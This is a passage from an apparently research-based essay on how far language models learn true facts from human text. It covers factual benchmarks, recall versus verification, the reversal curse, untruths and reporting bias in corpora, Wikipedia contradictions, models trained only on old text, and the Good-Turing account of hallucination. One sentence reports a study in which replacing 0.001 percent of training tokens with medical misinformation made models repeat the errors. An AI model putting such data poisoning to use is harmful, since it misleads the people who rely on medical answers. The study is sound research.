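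### Closed-book scores

Question sets have the opposite weakness, because their writers tend to look for questions that models get wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test that includes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 short questions that models answer without search. The questions reflect what users ask about, such as a boxer's record or the boiling point of triphosgene. The team kept a question only if five open models had all failed it and human annotators had found the answer in Wikipedia. The results date from December 2025.

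| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

Google's own models lead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the initial answers (using search) and graded the results. But three annotators checked each answer, and a panel of judges from different companies gave the same ranking, so the order is probably sound.

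GPT-5 mini wrote most of LLMpedia, where the evidence contradicted about one claim in a hundred. On FACTS, it declined two thirds of the questions and got about half of the rest wrong. A model writing an article can fill it with facts it is likely to get right, but a user who needs one particular fact can't let the model pick a different one. For that user, the FACTS result is the better guide to what happens with hard questions, while the LLMpedia result is more relevant to browsing.

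*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduces a similar set of questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in September 2025. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the set has 1,000 questions, and about two fifths of the answers are dates or numbers. Models with access to tools answered almost all of them correctly, so they evidently understood the questions but lacked the facts when they had no tools.

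Newer scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions in six fields that a language model generated from academic and industry sources. Its main score penalises wrong answers more than declining to answer (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A later results page from Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 percent correct, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56 percent.

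In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. A score of 57 percent on a question set filtered for difficulty can't mean that a model holds 57 percent of an encyclopedia. To measure that, researchers would have to draw claims from an encyclopedia at random and ask the model about each one. Neither FACTS Parametric, which selects difficult questions, nor LLMpedia, which lets the model choose the claims, does this.

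### Common facts and rare ones

If storage depends on repetition, as the experiments with invented biographies suggest, models should be worse at recalling facts that few people have written down. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that models answered a question correctly more often when more of the pretraining documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Petroni and colleagues had already found part of this pattern in BERT, which did better when the answer was a word that appeared often in its training text. The frequency of the subject made no such difference. Guessing could also explain the BERT result, because a model that favours common answers will be right more often when the answer is common.

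In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on three kinds of public record from 2002 to 2024. Many websites repeat the closing prices of the S&P 500, fewer repeat NBA scores, and hardly any repeat the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. The models recalled recent events better than old ones. Their recall became reliable from an earlier year for the prices than for the scores, and it was not fully reliable for the lottery in any year. This suggests that models recall facts better when more websites repeat them. The researchers couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, and the three records differ in other ways (a lottery draw has several numbers to remember, for example). But the improvement over time within each record also fits this explanation, since the web has grown.

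Larger models recall more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 93 models with published sizes and found that size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in their scores on factual questions. It also found that a scientist's citation count did not by itself determine whether a leading model recognised the name, a result that a simple count of mentions doesn't explain. Citations are only a rough measure of how much text there is about a person, and a name in a reference list gives a model little to learn about that person.

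### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap between recognition and recall in models. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They then trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on those sentences alone. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure (generation) and to judge whether a proposed cure was right (verification).

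Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. For a while, verification was well above chance but generation was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, though in one small model it lasted until the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly, and its curve didn't show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

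Part of the explanation is that verification is an easier task. The model has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas to generate a name it has to get a whole sequence of tokens right. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by measuring how far a model improves on always giving the same verdict. If a share α of the statements that users propose are false, the model's accuracy as a verifier is

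$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false})$$

Always accepting would score 1 − α, and always rejecting would score α, so they subtract the larger of the two.

On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time when asked directly. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Its usefulness as a verifier depends on how many of a user's proposed scores are wrong. If half are wrong, it is accurate 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always giving the same verdict. If only one in ten is wrong, its accuracy is about 81 percent, and the user would do better to accept every score, which would be right 90 percent of the time.

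Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of one of these games and ask the model about each score. Alice is right. The model accepts only Alice's score 70 percent of the time, only Bob's 2.4 percent, both about 10 percent, and neither 17.6 percent. These figures come from multiplying the two rates above, which assumes that the model's mistakes on the two questions are independent.

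The experiments added invented facts to models after pretraining, so they don't directly show what happens during pretraining. The results for the large commercial models make it likely that something similar happens there. Step 3 therefore needs a qualification, because a user can usually get a well-covered fact by asking for it, but may have to supply a less common one and ask whether it is right.

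### The model beside the reference work

A model can cover subjects that an encyclopedia leaves out, and 433 of the 1,000 subjects in LLMpedia's random sample had no Wikipedia article. Which subjects a model covers is hard to predict, though. The three models started from the same name and each wrote about 120,000 articles for the comparison, but only 7.3 percent of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. These shared subjects were mostly well known, and Wikipedia had articles on 94 percent of them. Gaps are also harder to spot in a model than in an encyclopedia with an index, because a model may write an article on a subject it holds no information about.

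Unlike an encyclopedia entry, what a model writes about a subject also depends on how it is asked, even apart from the problem of facts that appeared in only one wording. Saeed and Razniewski found that GPT-5 mini wrote more accurate articles if it first listed what it knew about the subject. In a trial on 500 articles, this raised the share of supported claims from 89.5 to 93.0 percent. Letting the model reason for longer before writing made the articles slightly less accurate, apparently because it added speculative details.

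A language model that trains on "A is B" doesn't thereby learn "B is A", a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the reversal curse. For example, a model may be able to name an actor's mother but not identify her son from her name. A reader could use the same printed sentence to look up either person. The prediction loss helps to explain the failure. When a sentence names the actor first, training on it rewards the model for predicting his mother's name from his, but not for predicting his name from hers.

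In 2026, Davidson and colleagues still treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure to infer what the training text implies. The curse matters less for famous facts, because writers state them in both orders. It should matter most for people who appear in the text only as somebody's relative or colleague. A model asked to name someone's son might sometimes get around it by thinking of likely candidates and checking each one, since it can verify more facts than it can generate.

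When a fact changes, an encyclopedia editor deletes the old statement, but a model trained on the new fact can go on accepting the old one. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them further on sentences with a new answer in place of the old one. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. The new training text did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and news reports often leave this out too.

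The commercial models showed a milder form of the same confusion about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. When the researchers proposed a wrong song for a given position and week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. The models seem to have stored the right songs and positions but linked them only loosely to the dates.

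The last difference is that the model gives no sources. To check LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had to look for evidence themselves. They found no usable page on any of their approved websites for 28.2 percent of the subjects that Wikipedia lacked.

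## The ways in which human writing is untrue

Step 4 of the argument is that human text is mostly true and complete, or that its faults cancel out. Counting false sentences would not show whether the text is true enough, because a false sentence in a newspaper may mislead thousands of readers, while the same sentence in a novel misleads nobody who knows it is a novel. What a model learns from the sentence depends on whether it can tell novels from newspapers.

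### Eight kinds of untruth

| Kind | Example | Are the words false? | Does the writer assert them? | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An encyclopedia gives an architect's age as 29 when he was 34 | Yes | Yes | His birth date in another article |
| Shared misconception | "We use ten percent of our brains" | Yes | Yes, and so do many others | Specialist sources |
| Outdated statement | "Herbert Hoover is President of the United States" | Now, but not in 1930 | Yes, at the time | The date of publication |
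| Fiction | A comic story from 1905 describes events in 1953 | Yes | No | The cover, the style, the dates |
| Irony | "Great service, only two hours for a sandwich" | Yes ("great service") | No, the writer means the opposite | The clash with the rest of the sentence |
| Advocacy | Two histories credit rival groups with the same reform | Often not | Yes | The writers' interests, and the other side's account |
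| Deliberate lie | A thief tells a court that he has never seen the stolen watch | Yes | Yes, without believing them | His motive, other witnesses |
| False claim quoted in order to reject it | "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" | Only the part after "that" | No | The words "it is a myth that" |

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the wrong age for the architect Lúcio Costa. The article on Costa gives a birth date that makes him 34. The editor may have accidentally used Niemeyer's age for Costa. Another writer is unlikely to make the same slip, so a reader who looks at several sources will probably find the right age.

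Checking a claim against many texts fails when the claim is a shared misconception, because writers pick it up from one another. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) discusses the widespread belief that people used to be kinder and more honest than they are now. The belief is probably wrong, since people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly level in repeated surveys. Yet someone who checked it against a hundred opinion columns might well become more convinced of it.

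Some outdated statements were once true. "Hoover is president" was true in 1930, and adding the date makes it permanently true. The claim that burning wood releases phlogiston was never true, even when eighteenth-century chemists believed it, because phlogiston does not exist. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a paper in economic history, notes that old scientific texts treated phlogiston and the ether as valid concepts like any others. A chemistry textbook of the time could have met every requirement for reference knowledge and still have been wrong about fire.

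Advocacy can mislead without making any false statements. In a 1922 history of Indian education, the nationalist Baman Das Basu credited Indians with introducing Western education and pointed out that the Hindu College was older than Thomas Macaulay's minute on the subject. A colonial government commission had written in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive and that a government resolution followed immediately. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, uses Basu's passage as the right answer and the commission's as a wrong answer to a question about Basu's view. All the facts in both passages could be correct, but the two sides selected different facts, and checking each sentence separately would not reveal that selection.

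The thief's case is different again, because the court reporter accurately recorded his false denial. Trial records therefore contain accurate reports of false statements. A good liar also tries not to leave any sign in his words, so a reader has to look elsewhere for evidence of the lie.

### Which cues reach a model

Some of these signs are words in the document, such as "it is a myth that", so they reach the model with the rest of the text. The cover and the publisher's name reach it only if the people who prepared the corpus kept them. A second source may be elsewhere in the corpus, but it usually isn't in the model's context while the model predicts the first, and no model can check the architect's birth certificate.

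Preparing a corpus often removes the publishing details printed around a text. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913 to train a model called TypewriterLM. To keep modern material out, they deleted title-page lines with prices and publishers' addresses, and credits for editors and shorthand writers. TypewriterLM handles at most 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, so even if the title pages had been left in, it would have predicted most of any novel without the title page in its input.

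The date is the most important context for an outdated statement, and it is often missing or wrong. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Classical Chinese written before 1840, using collections that give no publication dates. The first attempt to date the books assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The writing gave little help, because the written language changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790. After a careful second attempt, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924, mixed in with the old text.

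Software can also mistake one kind of untruth for another. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and searched it for later dates, which can be a sign of misfiled modern books. The false alarms included a humorous story from 1905 set in 1953 and a loan contract from 1908 with repayments until 1968, though anyone reading the pages would understand why they mention later dates.

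When the cue is in the text, its position matters. "It is a myth that" comes before the false claim, so the model can connect the claim with the warning. In a trial record, the verdict comes after the thief's denial, so training rewards the model for predicting the denial just as it would if the denial were true. The model can learn from the verdict that such denials are often false, but the verdict doesn't change the loss on the denial.

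A model can also misread an explicit cue. The software that Semnani and colleagues used to find contradictions relies on a language model, and it could flag "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round". Both statements can be true, since each reports a belief. A reader would make the same mistake by attributing a myth to the person rejecting it.

There is good evidence that models use information about where a text comes from. Each question in *Chronologic* comes with a description of its source, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the questions, GPT-5.4's score on knowledge and inference fell from 93.1 to 85.9 percent. On questions that asked for a passage in the style of a particular writer or character, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 percent. The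 same ability could help models handle false statements, which tend to cluster in certain documents, but only where something in the text identifies the kind of document.

### How much of a corpus is reference work

Reference works make up a tiny part of the text that models train on. For the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues mixed sources in roughly these proportions:

| Source | Share of 5.9 trillion tokens |
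|---|---|
| Web pages | 76% |
| Academic PDFs | 14% |
| Computer code | 7% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Wikipedia and Wikibooks come to about 2.5 billion tokens, or one in every 2,400 in the corpus. The full share of reference material is larger, because the web pages include other encyclopedias, dictionaries and copies of Wikipedia articles, and many of the academic PDFs resemble textbooks. But most of the corpus is ordinary web writing, so whether the text is "mostly true" depends mainly on writers who have no editor checking their sources.

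A small amount of false text can have a disproportionate effect on a model. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that models became more likely to repeat medical errors when misinformation replaced 0.001 percent of their training tokens.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Even reference works contain errors. To estimate how many, a researcher would normally need to know whether each statement is true. Semnani and colleagues avoided this by looking for contradictions, since two contradictory statements can't both be true.

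Researchers drew 700 facts, each a short statement with a single piece of information, at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE, a program that combines a language model with a search tool, then searched the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that conflicted with each fact. It can look up unfamiliar terms or work out whether two people with the same name are different. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the 700. With 99 percent confidence, the rate lies between 1.6 and 5.0 percent, which would be between 38 million and 122 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

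In a collection of 331 contradictory facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, 54.7 percent of the contradictions involved numbers. In 23 percent of all cases, the two numbers differed by a single unit, often a year or a century. For example, one article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, while another dates the seal it appears on to about 2690 BC, in the 27th. Another 10.6 percent of the contradictions came from different definitions of the same term, so neither writer was necessarily wrong.

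The 3.3 percent figure measures contradictions, not errors. If one statement in each contradictory pair is false, and the sampled fact is the false one about half the time, then contradictions reveal errors in about 1.6 percent of facts. Checking for contradictions also misses a false statement about something mentioned nowhere else, or a misconception that every article repeats.

In the audit of LLMpedia, Wikipedia contradicted 1.2 percent of the claims that GPT-5 mini made in a random sample of articles. At least 3.3 percent of Wikipedia's own statements contradict something else in Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, because the audit checked claims only against Wikipedia's article on the same subject, but some of the model's supposed errors could be Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's contradictions also affect tests built from it. Semnani and colleagues found that another passage in Wikipedia contradicted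 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a widely used set of claims.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can study how false text affects a model by training a "vintage model" only on text from before a chosen date, since nobody can remove every false statement from a modern corpus. Its training text contains the mistakes of that time but not the later corrections. If next-word prediction led models to the truth even when the text was wrong, a model trained on text from before 1930 would agree with a modern one about chemistry, since chemicals reacted the same way then as they do now.

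Talkie was the largest such model when it was released in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training its 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The team released both models on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, which offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

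Talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but scored lower on knowledge questions. Many of those questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap between the two models. At least part of a modern model's knowledge therefore comes from text written since 1930. The rest of the gap needs a different explanation, such as the subjects that old books cover or the quality of the scans.

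Luo and colleagues tested cutoffs in more detail with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They first measured each model's total prediction loss on the description of an event, in bits, divided by the description's length in bytes, which allowed them to compare models with different tokenizers fairly. For TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on text up to 1913, the loss per byte began to rise shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. Talkie showed a similar rise around its own, later cutoff. For the modern Llama 3.1 8B, the loss per byte stayed fairly flat throughout.

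They also asked the models what each event was and when it happened, using 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could identify and date. The strict score requires the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the lenient score ignores the year.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
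| Talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The base models did badly partly because the test consists of direct questions. Even the best vintage model could correctly date and describe only about a third of the events before its cutoff, so these models are unreliable sources even on their own period. The events also came from a modern list and passed through a modern model, which favours events that people still write about.

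Liu's experiment with Chinese text isolates the effect of the training documents better than a comparison between Talkie and a modern model can. Liu trained small models of identical design on different selections of books, then measured their surprise, relative to a modern model's, at year-by-year histories that scholars compiled later. For a model whose text stopped at 1840, surprise was 33 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Adding later court records to the training text reduced this gap to 16 percent. The two models' scores began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The models thus learned about the years their sources covered, and the official cutoff date mattered only because it affected which sources were included.

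These results mostly show that vintage models lack later information. A model that was never trained on a modern account of fire might still not mention phlogiston. To show that a model adopts the beliefs of its time, a test has to count what the model asserts, and none of these studies does so for superseded science. *Chronologic* comes closest, with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The correct answer is the one a writer of the period gave, so a model is marked correct for giving the period's account whether or not that account is true.

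Underwood and colleagues tested whether open models gave the period answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, many of them from old textbooks and reference books, Talkie's base model did so 44.0 percent of the time and its modern twin 34.1 percent. This gap is encouraging evidence that Talkie learned its period's account of the world, but some of it probably reflects style, because a model trained on old prose assigns old prose a higher probability regardless of its content. Talkie's lead was larger, at 39.5 to 18.2 percent, on fill-in-the-blank questions, where longer answers give style more influence.

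When models could write their own answers, the ranking changed completely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent on the knowledge and inference questions, against 22.6 percent for the post-trained version of Talkie, which is much smaller and worse at following instructions. GPT-6 Astra was presumably also trained on plenty of old text and later writing about the period, and it can give the old answer when a prompt specifies the date. A modern model can evidently learn an outdated account of the world alongside the current one.

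A vintage model also learns only the published account of its period. Underwood and colleagues warn that books and newspapers disproportionately record the experience of elites. For similar reasons, Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. Vintage models can also reproduce the prejudice in their sources. Kocur's Polish models learned to produce antisemitic statements just from predicting the newspapers and books of the period.

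### Leaks and bad scans

One problem with comparing old and new text is leakage, in which later text gets into the training corpus. An early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, although it misdated two 1933 laws to 1935. The 13-billion-weight version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

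The table's low rates of correct answers about later events don't rule out more leakage. A model that can describe only half of the events its corpus was meant to include will probably miss many of the later events that leaked in. Leaks of modern values or assumptions would be even harder to find. But leakage makes a vintage model more like a modern one, so it can't explain why the two differ. If anything, a clean corpus would make the differences larger.

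Bad scans have the opposite effect. Everything in Talkie's corpus had to be transcribed from paper, usually by software that makes many mistakes. In Kocur's Polish sample, 45 percent of passages were too corrupt for a person to correct. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30 percent as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. So some of the remaining gap between Talkie and its twin probably comes from scanning errors rather than from what people knew in 1930.

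A bad scan can create a false statement that nobody wrote. Kocur found that software had turned the year 1289 in a nineteenth-century Polish encyclopedia into 1989. The printed date was correct, but the model still received a false one. Newer transcription software that uses a language model makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into old texts.

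### Old claims in modern text

Ordinary models have a milder version of the vintage problem, because their corpora combine text from many years. Copies of a retracted scientific paper, and articles about it, remain online. The retraction is often a separate notice, so a model may train on the original claim many times without seeing the correction in the same document. A reader on the journal's website can see the notice above the paper, but the training corpus may contain only the paper's text.

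*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a modern assistant, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeats an invalidated scientific claim without properly accounting for the later correction. This shows that a recent cutoff date is not enough to keep a model's answers up to date, although one example can't show how common the problem is.

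## What human writing leaves out

Step 4 of the argument requires the text to be complete as well as true. Even if a corpus contained no false sentences, a model could still learn a wrong picture of the world from it, because writers choose what to mention. Few people write that a friend arrived on time or that they themselves were breathing.

### Why the obvious goes unsaid

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. They measured it using Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

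| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "my eyes", "her eye" etc. | 18,455,030 | "my spleen", "her spleen" etc. | 47,216 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

According to American figures for 2006, motorcycles were about 650 times as likely as planes to crash per mile traveled, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

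Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. People expect a pencil to be yellow, so a writer mentions its colour only if it is unexpected, such as blue. The second is that people write about what interests them, so someone reporting on a forest fire counts the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed.

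Even true sentences can lead to false conclusions because of what they leave out. Cyc, an older AI program that reasons from a large collection of commonsense facts, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its data were famous.

Text can still imply facts that nobody states. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people have two legs, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that they normally sleep every day, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that most trees have some. Gordon and Van Durme suggested collecting commonsense knowledge from sentences like these. A language model may also learn from them, since knowing what writers take for granted helps to predict their next words.

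### Green bananas

Colour is a convenient test because people agree about it but rarely mention it. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A model that gives "green" a higher probability than "yellow" after "she ate a" may be predicting the text well. It is wrong about the world only if it gives "green" the higher probability after "most bananas are".

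In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then tested text-only models on sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". For objects with one typical colour, the best model, RoBERTa, picked the right colour 42.9 percent of the time. Choosing the colour that most often preceded the object's name in Google Books was right 43.9 percent of the time. For these objects, the models' colour rankings correlated more closely with the book counts (0.63 on average) than with people's ratings (0.40).

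Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger text-only models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3 percent of the single-colour objects right, Google's largest PaLM model 80.8 percent, and the smallest GPT-3 model 19.7 percent. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, the correlation between its answers and people's ratings over all the objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

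So the 2021 conclusion was too strong, at least for colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may learn what "most" implies, because writers who mention an unusual colour seldom put "most" in front of it. They also point out that the books are not the models' training text, and that longer passages may state typical colours in ways that two- and three-word counts miss. The ability also depended on the prompt, since the largest PaLM model scored only 53.0 percent without the five examples.

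### What pictures add

A photograph of a banana shows that it is yellow even if the photographer wouldn't think to mention it. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, recovered people's colour ratings better than the text-only models did. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether image-processing networks still encode an object's usual colour when given a photograph converted to grey. They fitted a linear probe to predict that colour from the networks' internal vectors. On kinds of object that the probe had not seen, it was right 48.0 percent of the time for the largest version of DINOv2 and 41.8 percent for the smallest. Always guessing the most common colour would be right about 14 percent of the time. DINOv2 learns from images without captions, so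 it can't have picked up the colours from text.

A model that has learned what is typical may report it even when the picture shows something else. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models got only around 30 percent right when asked about the colours of counterintuitive objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five commercial models were right on 0.44 percent of altered car logos and 17.57 percent of altered shoe logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Adding the brand's name to the altered pictures lowered the models' counting accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that associations from text were part of the problem.

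Models also don't reliably agree with people about typical colours. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses a board game in which players match words to squares on a grid of colours. Models trained on images chose much the same squares as people for "banana" and "pumpkin", but put "apple" on a blue square and "sand" on a green one.

Captions also have a reporting bias. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in LAION-2B, a large web collection, only 0.1 percent of captions describe where one visible thing is relative to another and another 0.1 percent say what is absent, while 3.2 percent contain the word "black".

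In one test, a model must choose the true caption from four of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". The CLIP models scored between 11.5 and 15.5 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Larger versions did hardly any better. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, 64.7 percent, though it and the other commercial models in the study date from 2024.

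Kamath and colleagues then had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, only 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Adding captions translated from other languages to the training data did not improve a CLIP model's overall performance on the tests either. Different people who describe the same picture tend to leave out the same things, which is a problem for the idea in step 4 that the faults of text cancel.

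### Missing steps, failures, skills and doubts

Finished writing usually leaves out the work that led to it. Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a book can be produced one word at a time from beginning to end, although writing one generally takes many rounds of revision. The training corpus contains the published version. Similarly, a worked answer in a textbook may skip steps that readers can do in their heads, and a model trained on it must predict the result without seeing those steps.

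Hardly anyone writes down the steps of counting the letters in a word. When Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. The missing text is at most part of the explanation, because models also receive words as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting harder.

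Failed attempts are scarce in writing too. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race". A published proof likewise gives the approach that worked and usually omits the ones the mathematician abandoned. A model can be trained on thousands of such proofs and get few examples of someone recognising a dead end.

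Some practical knowledge never gets into text because people learn it by handling things, in some cases before they can talk. One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples is that nobody can grab an object that is out of reach. People learn much of a craft the same way. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth, but bakers learn what that feels like by kneading.

People who don't know an answer seldom write a page saying so. If someone asks on a web forum when a minor engineer was born, a thousand readers may not know and move on, while one person who thinks they know replies with a date. Only that reply gets into the corpus. Kalai and Vempala point out that text also rarely changes course mid-sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea". A model therefore lowers its loss by predicting a date after "The engineer was born on", even if it has learned nothing about the engineer.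 This probably helps explain why the models trained on invented biographies gave confident details about people who weren't in them.

### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians can estimate how many facts a text omits from how often it repeats the facts it includes. Suppose a corpus has n documents that each state one person's birthday. Take one document away at random. The chance that none of the others gives the same birthday is the number of birthdays that appear exactly once, divided by n. If the next document to arrive is like those already in the corpus, the chance that its birthday is new should be about the same:

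$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It works no matter how unevenly the facts are distributed, and its typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A fact that appears exactly once is called a singleton fact, and the share of statements that are singletons is called the singleton rate.

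For example, suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of a million better-known people, 80 times each. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are singletons, so it is 20 percent, even though about 95 percent of the people have their birthday stated only once. According to the estimate, about one in five further statements would give a birthday that the corpus lacks.

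### Why a well-calibrated base model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate with hallucination. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as someone's birthday or who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which no rule or pattern could reveal.

1. About 20 percent of new statements will give birthdays that the training text lacks, so a model that predicts such text well has to reserve about 20 percent of its probability for them.
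2. The model has no evidence about which of these birthdays are right, so the best it can do is spread the probability over all the possible dates.
3. For each person, 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false statements.

A model could avoid these falsehoods by only repeating statements from its training text, but it would then give every new birthday a probability of zero, so its prediction loss would be infinite on the first new birthday. It would also be badly calibrated, because it would give all its probability to statements that make up only 80 percent of new text. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts rather than tokens. If a calibrated model produces each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements appear in real text with that probability on average.

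Their result is that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

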